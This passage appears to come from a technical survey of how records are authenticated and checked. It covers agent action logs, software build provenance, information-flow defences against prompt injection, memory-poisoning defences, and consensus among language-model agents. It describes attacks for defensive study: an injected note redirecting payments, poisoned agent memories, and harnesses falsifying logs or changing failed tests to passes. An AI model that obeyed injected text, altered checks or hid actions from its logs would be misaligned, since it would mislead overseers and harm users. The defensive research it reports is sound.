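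Brito and Baquero had more success with a manifest, a short description sent with the cache. The manifest names the specialist, the session and the model, and includes digests of the written message and the cache. The sender protects it with an HMAC, a digest that depends on a secret key. In replays of earlier runs, the check accepted all 774 unchanged caches and rejected all 295 that had changed after the specialist sent them. Dropping the specialist whose cache was rejected and using the others brought accuracy back to 34%.

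A correct implementation should produce these perfect scores, so they are not evidence of unusual strength. Most of the old runs had not kept full caches, so the replays checked recorded identities and descriptions instead. Separate small tests on real caches detected a change to a single number. In a dispute between firms, an HMAC is weaker evidence than a signature because the receiver holds the same key as the sender and could have made the HMAC itself.

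The manifest does not protect the coordinator from misused authority, where a compromised specialist produces a harmful cache and authenticates it with the proper key. Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, try to close this gap by hiding a faint keyed pattern in the cache's numbers. Their checker recognised the pattern in all 1,500 genuine handoffs with no false positives, and in another test it identified all 17 layers that had changed in a model's cache. They argue that even a compromised agent cannot produce a valid pattern without the secret key, but their system gives every agent its own key, so a compromised agent already has one. They acknowledge covering this case only partly, by checking whether earlier agents' patterns survive at later stages.

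### Tamper-evident records of agent actions

Several 2026 designs apply hash chains and Merkle trees to the actions of AI agents. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, record eight things about each action, including what the model proposed, who approved it, what ran and what changed. Their recorder chains the records, builds a Merkle tree for every 100, and puts each root on a public blockchain. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic actions at ten positions and added the protections one at a time:

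| Change to the log | Detected with a hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With roots on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping a second version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the very last record, because no later record contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught these changes because the tampered record no longer matched the stored tree. An intruder with full control of the computer could presumably rewrite the tree too. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar log for agents' permissions, warns that only a copy of the chain's latest hash, kept elsewhere, can expose someone who rewrites the whole table.

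The protection is fast and cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system took about 48 microseconds for a typical action, and they estimate the blockchain fees at $2.30 per 100,000 actions. If an agent takes one action per second, a root leaves the computer every 100 seconds. After an intruder takes over the computer, the system can protect the records whose roots have already left, but nobody can rely on what the recorder writes afterwards.

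A permanent log can also conflict with a legal duty to delete personal data. The design in *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old records but keeps their digests, so the chain can still be verified.

The value of an outside copy depends on who keeps it. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source recorder that a software vendor can build into its agent so that customers can check the log. The vendor could still delete a day's records and rebuild the chain, so an outside witness has to store the number of records and the latest hash. A vendor that acts as its own witness gives the customer no extra assurance. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recorder, plans to earn money by running an outside witness.

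### Events that nobody logged

A witness can detect a missing record only if the record was once in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly leave out the problem of records that were never logged, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot solve it.

Suppose a firm says that a person approved every external email its agent sent in March. In one possible history, the agent sent three emails, all approved and logged. In another, it also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and any copy of its head that a witness holds are identical in both histories, so an auditor who sees only the log and endorses the firm's claim would be wrong in the second.

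A separate record can help an auditor check whether a signed log is complete. In Zhao's worked example, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The auditor still can't say who sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. One email that the agent certainly sent, with no approval in a complete record of approvals, would disprove the firm's claim that every email the agent sent was approved. Supporting the claim takes more evidence, because the auditor needs an independent record that would have captured every email.

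In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness in working software, asking whether an outsider could check an agent's log. An agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, usually writes this log. The researchers gave the coding harness aider a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs, half with a reply from the model missing and half with an invented sentence. The chain passed verification every time, but a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed the false records in all 28 runs.

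Records can also go missing without an attacker. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the unmodified SWE-agent harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its logs were incomplete in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Nothing in the logs looked wrong, and the researchers found the gaps only by comparing the logs with the outside ledger. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

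Comparing logs with an outside ledger detected far more alterations than reading the logs carefully. The best model detected about half of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, while a panel of people detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. In a test whose rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, comparison with the ledger detected 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs.

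The outside ledger also has an operator who could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and every one matched. The ledger alone can't reveal a harness that sends false results to the model as well as to the log, because the traffic it records then contains the same false results. When they tested this, the harness changed failed software tests to passes, and a separate record of how each test program had ended exposed all 11 cases.

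### Receipts from the other side

Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request write the record. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log with witnesses. Neither the agent nor the company running it holds the service's key, so they cannot forge or rewrite its receipts. This suits the buyer's payment agent well, since its bank could issue a receipt for every payment. It helps less when an agent uses services that issue no receipts, or when a service colludes with the agent's operator. Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to take part.

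Standards for agent records are at an early stage. IETF's *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) compares itself with at least seven other drafts. Toraman's June draft, *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), proposes registering signed and chained receipts with an outside transparency service to protect against second versions of a log and logs that have been cut short. An IETF draft from April proposes that an independent custodian hold the records and check their sequence for gaps. These drafts may never become standards.

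Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. According to Zhao, this requirement will begin to apply to the first group of uses on 2 December 2027. Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a dispute about an agent's actions, or who should write them.

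## What does a provenance record prove, and what does it leave out?

A tamper-evident log can show that a software package is the same file its publisher registered, but not how the publisher made it. Provenance is information about where a record or program came from and how it was made. npm has let publishers attach it to their packages since 2023. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares it to the history of owners that an art historian traces for a painting.

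### What a build attestation contains

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as a package. Build attestations commonly use a format from the in-toto framework (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019). Its *Statement layer specification* requires each statement to list files with their digests and include a claim about them. Verification software matches files by digest alone, so nobody can reuse one package's attestation for another by giving both the same name.

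For builds, the claim usually follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software on its way from source code to users. SLSA defines these main fields:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Builder | The platform that ran the build and recorded the provenance |
| Build type | The kind of process that ran, which determines how to read the other fields |
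| External parameters | Inputs that someone outside the platform chose, such as the source repository |
| Resolved dependencies | Files that the build fetched, as far as the platform knows |
| Run details | An identifier for this run, with its start and finish times |

A provenance record's list of dependencies may be incomplete, even at SLSA's highest build level. The record also has no field for what a build reads from or writes to a cache, so readers have to infer from the builder's identity whether its caches are safe. This matters for the TanStack case below.

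### Who signs it and who checks it

For npm packages, the build service starts the signing process instead of the developer. It sends a token that identifies the build run to Sigstore, the public signing service. Sigstore returns a signing certificate, which goes to the registry with the package (GitHub, 2023). The developer never holds a long-lived signing key that someone could steal.

A consumer who wants to verify a package follows roughly these steps, based on SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification:

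1. Check the signature against a list of trusted builders.
2. Compute the package's digest and compare it with the one in the attestation.
3. Look up the highest SLSA level at which the consumer trusts that builder.
4. Compare the source repository, build type and parameters with the expected values for that package.

The last step requires the consumer to know which values to expect. A consumer can accept the first version of a package and raise an alert if a later version comes from somewhere else. The producer can also publish the expected values, or the package's name can be the address of its repository, as in the Go programming language.

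SLSA warns that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". It recommends that registries check provenance when they receive a package, because this protects every user at once. A consumer who checks again is also protected if someone has broken into the registry. npm's *Viewing package provenance* describes a green tick on the npm website that leads to the package's build environment, source commit and public log entry, but the tick helps only people who look at it.

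### in-toto and the steps between source and user

A build is only one step in producing software, and an attacker can swap files between steps. The *in-toto security self-assessment* (Torres-Arias and Cappos, 2019) gives the example of Linux Mint, a version of the Linux operating system. Attackers sent its users to a modified download even though every package in it carried a signature.

With in-toto, a project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and how the output of one step becomes the input of another. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the command they ran and the digests of the input and output files. The user's software then checks that an authorised party signed each step and that the files match from one step to the next.

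The same idea would work for order 117. The seller's packer, the haulage firm and the buyer's dock would each sign for what they received and passed on. The records would conflict if the packer signed for four crates and the haulage firm for forty, but they would match, and be wrong, if the packer lied about the number and the other two signed for forty without counting.

A stolen key exposes only the steps it can sign for. An attacker who stole the key for the testing step could fake a passing test result but could not replace the finished program. The owner's key would let an attacker rewrite the whole layout, so Torres-Arias and Cappos advise keeping it offline. An owner can also require two signatures for an important step.

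### What level 3 adds to level 2

SLSA's *Build* levels measure how hard it is to forge provenance or tamper with a build:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps unsigned | Against mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Against tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds and protects its signing secrets | Against tampering during the build |

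At level 2, a developer who can influence the build may also be able to influence other builds or reach the signing credentials. A level 3 platform must prevent one run from affecting another, even within the same project, and must keep the signing credentials away from the steps that the project's developers write. Consumers then don't have to trust every developer who can change the pipeline, but they still have to trust the platform and its staff.

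### What the TanStack attestations proved

The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 carried valid attestations. The attacker's code had entered the release process through a poisoned cache, so it could obtain that process's identity token and sign through Sigstore. The attestations listed GitHub's hosted build service, TanStack's repository and its release workflow on the main branch. All three were correct, because the attacker's code was running there.

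In a post about the attack, SLSA's maintainers put npm's built-in provenance at level 2, because nothing in it requires the platform to isolate builds. VentureBeat and other outlets described these attestations as level 3. GitHub places its own attestations at level 2 by default and says builds can reach level 3 by running in a reusable workflow, a vetted set of build instructions that many projects share.

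SLSA's maintainers argue that a true level 3 platform would have stopped the TanStack attack at the cache. Level 3 forbids a build from doing three things that the attack did: putting false entries into a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, and influencing the environment of a later build.

The maintainers have an interest in showing that their standard did not fail, but they are right about the level. The specification included a rule against cache poisoning years before the attack. Still, a reusable workflow that restored the same poisoned cache would have been no safer, so a project needs to check whether its platform separates caches. In June, GitHub provided some of that separation by stopping less trusted jobs from modifying the shared cache.

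Even with perfect isolation, an attestation would show only that the platform had faithfully built the package from the source code. If a maintainer adds a backdoor to the source, a level 3 platform will build it and issue a correct attestation. SLSA's levels also do not cover whether a project has configured its jobs safely, so TanStack's risky trigger was outside their scope. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, says more generally that provenance provides a reliable link to the source, but users still have to judge the source itself.

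### Which additions would have helped?

SLSA's maintainers describe several ways to go beyond checking that an attestation is valid. The last column gives their likely effect on the TanStack attack.

| Addition | What it catches | Would it have helped TanStack's users? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on expected builder, repository and workflow | Packages from the wrong place | No, all three were as expected |
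| Policy requiring level 3 | Builds without isolation | Yes, but it would also have rejected ordinary npm packages |
| Records of code review | Changes that skipped review | No, the attacker never merged any code |
| Signed verification summary | Whatever the verifier tests for | Only if the verifier had a test that these packages failed |
| Alert when a failed run publishes a package | Publishing outside the normal steps | Yes, within minutes |
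| Independent rebuilding | Tampering in the original pipeline | Yes, for anyone who installed the rebuilt version |

A policy that specifies the expected repository is more useful in other cases. In October 2026, an attacker pointed LiteLLM's official pipeline at a lookalike repository. If an attestation had recorded that repository, a consumer could have compared it with the real one and rejected the release, even though the pipeline's signature was valid.

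Version 1.2 of SLSA added levels for source code. The records for these levels show who was involved in a change, whether the project had protected its main branch, and whether the change met the rules for review. If the project requires review, an attacker who stole a maintainer's account would also have to get past a reviewer. But a reviewer can approve malicious code without noticing, so the records are evidence of how a project decided to accept a change but don't establish whether the decision was right.

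Few organisations have time to check every attestation for every package they depend on. Verification summaries let a trusted verifier do this once and publish a signed result. This spares consumers most of the work, but they also inherit the verifier's mistakes and its choice of tests.

Ordinary provenance checks do not test whether a run succeeded. An alert on failed runs would have caught the TanStack uploads because the attacker's code broke the tests, but it would miss an attack that did not break them.

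Rebuilding the package depends less on the attacker's mistakes. Independent parties build it from the same source on their own computers and publish the result. They do not use the original project's cache, so the poisoned entry in TanStack's would not have reached them. Some projects have reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces an identical file. Anyone can then compare the rebuilt package's digest with the original's, and code that got in through the cache would make the two digests differ.

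Rebuilding also takes time, so it would not have protected someone who installed a TanStack package a minute after its release. It would work well with a cooldown, the waiting period that PyPI recommends, because the rebuilders could finish before most users installed the package. Many programs are not yet reproducible, because details such as the build time end up in the finished file. Rebuilding also cannot detect a backdoor in the source, because every honest rebuilder will reproduce it.

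### Labels that limit what data may authorise

The same question about origin applies to the actions of AI agents, which also combine material from many sources. Suppose someone adds a note to the ledger for order 117, asking the buyer's agent to send payment to a new bank account. The agent can't tell from the wording whether the seller has changed banks. But it could record that the account number came from a note, and refuse to use such a number in a payment.

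This approach is called information-flow control, and its theory dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data carries a label showing its origin or level of trust. Anything derived from several pieces takes the label of the least trusted one. A fixed rule outside the model determines which labels are enough to authorise each action. The rule for payments might accept an account number only from the buyer's register of suppliers. The agent could still read the note and mention it to a person.

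*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies provenance tracking to agents in a system called CaMeL. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. Another model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values such as names and dates. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of every value and checks a policy before each tool call.

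Hidden instructions in a document therefore cannot add a step to the program, and a value from that document cannot go anywhere the policy forbids. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and that someone has written suitable policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as email and banking, the paper's revised version reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL has particular trouble when the next step depends on what a document says, such as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email requests.

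FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels data by how far it can be trusted and who may see it. Untrusted text goes into a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the model reads the text, FIDES treats everything the model does next as influenced by that text, and the policy can block sensitive actions. The planner can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the text, such as a yes-or-no question, which leaves little room for an instruction to get through.

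Neither system checks whether the data is true. If the buyer's policy lets the seller's count determine the payment and the seller reports forty crates, the agent will pay for forty even if only four arrived.

### Keeping the label when an agent remembers

A label must also survive in an agent's memory, possibly for months. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways it can get lost. The agent may rewrite a claim from a web page in its own words, so that the claim looks like the agent's own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that an attacker supplied. An attacker may also plant the same claim several times, so that it seems well supported.

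When an agent saves an entry, Louck's defence, TMA-NM, records the entry's origin based on the channel it came through, never on its wording. Summaries of untrusted text stay untrusted, and so does the output of any tool that received untrusted input. The agent can use a value from an untrusted entry in a payment or similar action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user approves that exact action. For a new bank account, the two sources might be the buyer's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank.

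The main test used eight models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often an attack led the agent to take the attacker's chosen action:

| Defence | False entry with its origin visible | False entry with its origin disguised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging entries by their content | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing which entries came from which | 0% | 47% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

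Louck also tested a simplified stand-in for CaMeL and FIDES. The stand-in did badly because it treated everything in memory as clean, but its scores are not evidence about the real systems.

TMA-NM's zeros follow largely from its rules, which block any attack that stays labelled as untrusted. The test gave the monitor correct labels. The formal proof depends on a similar condition. A program checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions, and found no way to break the rule. Louck extends the argument to larger systems partly by hand.

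In practice, the likely weak points are the labels and the independence of the trusted sources. When Louck let the attacker control two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero. Counting sources from the same provider as one had the same effect if the attacker's two sources shared a provider.

The main drawback of TMA-NM is that it interrupts the user. Agents using it completed 95.9% of their tasks in a larger set of tests, the same as without it, but the user had to approve every legitimate action that relied on an untrusted value and lacked two confirmations. Removing the confirmation route cut task completion to 77%. Louck does not know how often two independent sources would be available in real work, so a firm could face many more approval requests than occurred in the tests.

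Judging entries by their content instead of their origin would avoid these requests, but Louck found no setting that was both safe and useful. When a language model scored entries for signs of malice, the only threshold that stopped every disguised attack also stopped every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed every legitimate action let about 26% of attacks succeed.

TMA-NM does not stop a false memory from affecting what the agent tells its user, and it does not cover memory that several agents share. It also depends on identifying which stored value the agent used. Some of Louck's tests identified that value by comparing text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

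### A certified limit on false answers

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tries to protect the agent's answers by having the server add a keyed digest (an HMAC) to every memory entry that arrives through the normal route. When the agent searches its memory, it ignores entries without a valid digest. This cut the success rate of attacks that write entries straight into the database from 93–100% to zero. It does nothing against a user who gets the agent to save a false claim in an ordinary conversation, because the server adds a valid digest to that claim too.

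Sharma's second measure limits how much such an entry can affect the agent's answer. The agent retrieves 20 relevant entries, draws five of them at random and answers the question. It repeats the draw and the answer five times, and a judging model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither. The agent then gives an answer with the most common label.

If one of the 20 entries is false, it has a 5 in 20 chance of appearing in any one draw. For the false answer to win a majority, the entry must appear in at least three of the five draws. The chance of that is

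10 × (¼)³ × (¾)² + 5 × (¼)⁴ × ¾ + (¼)⁵ ≈ 0.104

The attack should succeed at most 10.4% of the time, however persuasive the entry is. In 450 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded 8.0% of the time. When an attacker instead planted the claim through ordinary conversation with the agent, the attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without the defence and 5.3% with it.

The certificate has a small gap because its limit holds only if the software never settles a tie in the attacker's favour. With three possible labels, two malicious answers can tie for first place with two correct ones. The judge may also perform worse in real use than in the tests, where every question had a known correct answer and a known malicious one.

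The limit also rises quickly as false entries accumulate, to 40.2% with two among the 20 and 68.4% with three. In a smaller store with ten true entries and three false ones, attacks succeeded 92.7% of the time. Sharma suggests capping how much each user can write and rejecting near-duplicates, but an attacker with several accounts might get around the cap.

The sampling lowered the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 85%, because a random draw sometimes leaves out the entry the agent needs. Each question also takes ten model calls instead of one.

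Sharma compared the system with a simpler defence, modelled on A-MemGuard, that answers with and without memory and discards the memory if the two answers disagree. The simpler defence let through only 3.8% of attacks, but it comes with no guarantee. The questions were about a fictional company's policies, which a model could not know without its memory, so this defence would probably discard many true entries too. A firm that keeps its policies in an agent's memory would then lose much of the benefit of that memory.

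## How can a system check that an authentic record is also true?

Signatures, logs and provenance records help to show where a record came from, but a program can check whether the record is true only by comparing it with something else. Louck's memory defence relies partly on corroboration, which means checking a record against sources that do not fail in the same way.

### The middle of five readings

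Suppose a lending program collects five readings of the same price: 99, 100, 101 and two false readings of 10,000. Their mean is 4,060, which is far from any of the readings. Their median, the middle value when sorted, is 101. The false readings raise the median from 100 to 101, but they cannot push it outside the range of the honest readings, however large they are. If one of the other three sources also reported 10,000, the median would be 10,000. In general, a median of 2*f* + 1 readings can withstand *f* false ones.

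Chainlink's price feeds use this method. Independent computers, called nodes, each look up a price and sign it, and a smart contract publishes the median. Sevim and Torres (2026), in *Signals and Spoils*, examined 63 of these feeds on 10 October 2025, a day of record liquidations. A feed for the price of ether on Ethereum had 31 nodes, so 15 false reports could not have controlled its median. But 59.5% of the 3,765 prices its nodes submitted that day were identical to the last digit, which suggests that many nodes used the same data suppliers. If one supplier served 16 of the 31 nodes, a single error there could set the published price. The identical prices don't prove that any supplier served that many nodes, because they may come from several smaller groups of nodes with different suppliers.

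### Sources that copy one another

A tracking website and an inventory service that both copy the seller's ledger count as one source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes counting the smallest number of separate faults that could get a false claim approved. In one example, a claim needs approval from three of five reviewers. If one out-of-date data feed reaches three reviewers, the count is one. In another, two reviewers must both approve, and each queries a different API. The count is one, not two, if both APIs read the same database.

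Adding reviewers doesn't raise the count if three approvals are still enough, because the three who share a feed can still approve the claim on their own. Using a different model for each reviewer doesn't help either if they all read that feed. The operator has to give the reviewers separate evidence or change the voting rule. The count is accurate only if the list of what the reviewers share is complete, because each newly discovered connection can lower the count but not raise it. To check their method, He and Yu used proofs and simulations, not working agents.

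### Models that make the same mistakes

Reviewers can also fail together when their evidence is good. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's earlier finding that programs written independently for the same task can still have correlated failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found the same problem. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may not make their votes more independent.

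Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express the effect as a number of independent forecasters. For *N* agents whose errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten copies of a small Llama model had a correlation of about 0.7, so the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / 7.3). By the same formula, a thousand copies would also be equivalent to about 1.4. In the tests, groups of 5 to 40 agents were no more accurate than one agent. Ten agents that mixed Llama with another model family were equivalent to about 2.3 independent forecasters. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors look more correlated than usual.

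A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) gave three models the same search results and tested them on 1,189 questions about whether an event had happened. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76.1%, because confident models that were wrong led others to abandon correct answers. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and 97.9% of those answers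 were right. Kota proposes sending the rest to people. This rule would not catch a false article in the shared search results if it led all three models to the same wrong answer with high confidence.

### Agreement when some parties lie

A median works when one program collects all the readings. If several parties have to reach the same answer by exchanging messages, a liar can tell them different things. Byzantine agreement, which takes its name from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals planning an attack, is the problem of getting the honest parties to settle on the same value anyway. Without signatures, *n* parties can tolerate *f* liars only if

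*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Three parties cannot reliably agree if even one of them may lie. Suppose a loading dock reports its crate count to a buyer and an insurer. The dock tells the buyer it counted four crates, but the insurer tells the buyer that the dock reported forty. Either the dock or the insurer is lying, and the buyer cannot tell which.

Four parties can tolerate one liar. Suppose the dock also reports to the haulage firm, and all three recipients tell each other what they heard. If the insurer is lying, the buyer still hears "four" from both the dock and the haulage firm, and goes with the majority. If the dock is lying and gave each recipient a different number, all three end up with the same list and can apply the same rule to it, so they still agree.

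Five or six parties can tolerate only one liar, the same as four, while seven can tolerate two. Exact agreement despite *f* liars takes at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages, so four parties need two rounds to guard against one liar and seven need three to guard against two.

Signatures remove much of the difficulty because the insurer cannot forge the dock's signature on a count of forty. If the insurer has a signed count of forty and the buyer has a signed count of four, the dock has lied. If messages also arrive on time, the honest parties can agree on what one sender reported, no matter how many of the others lie. When each party starts with its own reading, more than half the parties must be honest to guarantee that the group adopts a value the honest ones share. If messages can be delayed for an unknown time, as on the internet, the 3*f* + 1 rule applies even with signatures.

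The protocol does not make the agreed value true. If the seller has written forty in the ledger and every other party honestly reads it from there, the protocol will produce forty. An honest party with a bad source does as much damage as a liar, so the limit of *f* must include both. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats language model errors as non-malicious faults and therefore requires only 2*f* + 1 agents. It still assumes that no more than *f* agents are wrong at once, which is hard to justify when models share so many of their mistakes.

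### Can groups of language models reach agreement?

The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but models that simply talk to each other may not follow one. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without liars succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Larger groups did worse. Merely warning Qwen3-14B that liars might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

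When the researchers added liars to the groups, most of the groups that failed ran out of time, and few agreed on a bad number. In a payment system, that would mean late payments more often than wrong ones.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a similar game with 15 honest agents and a varying number of liars. The agents often failed to agree even when there were few enough liars for the theory to guarantee a solution. Anand and Pappas then had ordinary software discard the few highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest, which works much like taking a median. Agreement rose to about 100%. Discarding six proposals from each end worked whether there were four liars, two or none, so an operator needs only an upper limit on the number of liars. But the liars in this test always pushed towards the extremes, and a subtler liar could stay within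 the range of honest proposals.

An agent's stated confidence is a poor basis for choosing between agents. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested groups of seven in which one agent lied and claimed complete confidence. In one test, GPT-5 and GPT-4o agents answered 30 common-sense questions. With an existing method that relies on stated confidence, average accuracy across the group fell from 69% to 14% as the agents exchanged answers. Accuracy stayed at 69.5% when each agent scored the answers it received and discarded the worst. Scoring works for questions that an agent can check by reasoning, but not for facts that require observation, such as how many crates are on a dock.

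Some protocols rely on a leader to propose each answer. Jo (2025) points out in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* that these protocols must start again whenever the leader is malicious, which is slow when every step waits for a language model. In Jo's alternative, some agents write answers and others score them independently. Lee and colleagues object that this method is fragile when the scores vary widely.

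Most of the models in these tests are small or old by late 2026 standards, and better ones may agree more often. Discarding extreme numbers is still worthwhile because ordinary software can do it with very little computation. Lee and colleagues' filter needs more computation because each agent calls its language model twice per round, once to score the answers it received and once to revise its own.

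### Averages over time and volume

A program that can read only one market can compare the current price with that market's recent prices. A time-weighted average weights each price by how long it lasted. The table shows this average for a token that normally costs $1.

| What happened | True price | Five-minute average | 30-minute average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false price of $100 for the last minute | $1.00 | $20.80 | $4.30 |
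| A real fall to $0.50 five minutes ago | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.92 |

Averaging prices over a longer period reduces the effect of a false price, but the average is also slower to reflect a real fall, so a lender using it would overvalue the collateral. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) warns of this danger in a fast crash. Taking the median of recent prices removes brief extremes more effectively, but *Ormer* (2024) reports that a median-based oracle on Ethereum costs about three times as much to query.

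A volume-weighted average gives larger trades more weight:

average = total money paid / total tokens traded

If traders buy 1,000 tokens at $1 and one token at $100, the volume-weighted average price is $1,100 / 1,001, or about $1.10. If the only trade is one token at $100, the average is $100, and it would be the same for a trade of any size because there are no other trades to weigh it against. This is how the false price got through at YieldBlox. A volume-weighted average therefore needs a minimum amount of trading and a rule for what to do when there isn't enough.

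Chainlink says its feeds weight prices by trading volume across many exchanges and that its data suppliers filter out anomalies. Covering many exchanges protects against manipulation of one small exchange, but not against manipulation of an asset that hardly trades anywhere.

### Limits on sudden changes

A program can also reject any price outside fixed bounds or too far from the last one, but real prices sometimes move that far. When the cryptocurrency Luna collapsed in May 2022, an automatic minimum-price limit stopped its Chainlink feed from following the price down. The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) reports that Venus, a lending protocol, still valued Luna at about $0.107 when the market price was $0.01. Two accounts deposited 230 million Luna, which Venus counted as more than $24 million of collateral but was worth about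 $2.3 million. They borrowed about $13.5 million against it, and Venus put its loss at about $11 million. Another lender, Blizz Finance, lost more than $8.3 million and shut down.

The limit was meant to protect against flash crashes and manipulation, much as Aave's cap was meant to stop inflated rates. In both cases a safeguard replaced a true value with a false one, and the programs that read it could not detect the error. A feed that reaches its limit would be safer if it reported that it had no reliable price, provided that lenders had decided in advance how to respond.

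A lender can also adjust its terms according to how uncertain a price is. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends reporting this uncertainty with the price, so that lenders can adjust their collateral requirements and borrowing limits. For example, if sources report prices between $0.80 and $1.20 for a token, a lender could value it as collateral at $0.80. Borrowers would get smaller loans while the sources disagreed, but nobody would have to decide which source was right.

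### Is the price still current?

A staleness check rejects readings older than a set limit, and the right limit depends on when the feed updates. According to Sevim and Torres, the ether price feed on Ethereum updates when the price has moved by more than 0.5%, or after an hour without an update. With ether at $2,000, a price that is 50 minutes old should still be within about $10 of the market. The equivalent feed on Arbitrum, another blockchain, updates after a move of only 0.05% but can otherwise wait 24 hours. If that feed stops working in a quiet market, a staleness check may not detect the failure for most of a day.

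Deployed price feeds usually stay close to market prices. An early study, *A First Look into DeFi Oracles* (2020), found average deviations below 2% in most cases. The gaps widen when prices move fast. *Pricing of wrapped Bitcoin and Ethereum on-chain options* (2025) describes a comparison around the collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022, in which a Chainlink feed set to update after a 2.5% price move could lag on volatile days.

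More frequent updates help but do not remove the problem. *A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) compared 164,002 prices from the Pyth oracle with those on the exchange OKX over about 57 days. The typical Pyth price was two seconds old, and about 21% were at least five seconds old. Older prices tended to be further from the exchange's. A program with a five-second limit would have rejected that 21%, though most of those prices were probably good enough for a loan, if perhaps not for fast trading.

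### Halts

A trading halt stops activity for a set time after a sharp price move, so people can look for the cause before anyone has established which price is right. This only helps if the halt triggers when it should. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the US exchange pause never started after a false headline, while faster automatic halts worked.

When a price feed halts, every system that acts on the price also has to stop using it. In the Luna collapse, the feed stopped following the market, but the lenders kept lending against its last price. Chainlink said some of its users had paused their own applications in time and it had reminded others to do so.

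Halts can also do harm. Venus allowed no liquidations during its 48-hour pause, so it could not sell collateral that was still losing value. An attacker might also trigger a halt deliberately to stop honest users from trading or repaying. Basing the halt on the median of several sources makes this harder, because one false reading is not enough to trigger it. A genuine panic can still trigger a halt when people most want to sell.

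### Comparing with the primary system

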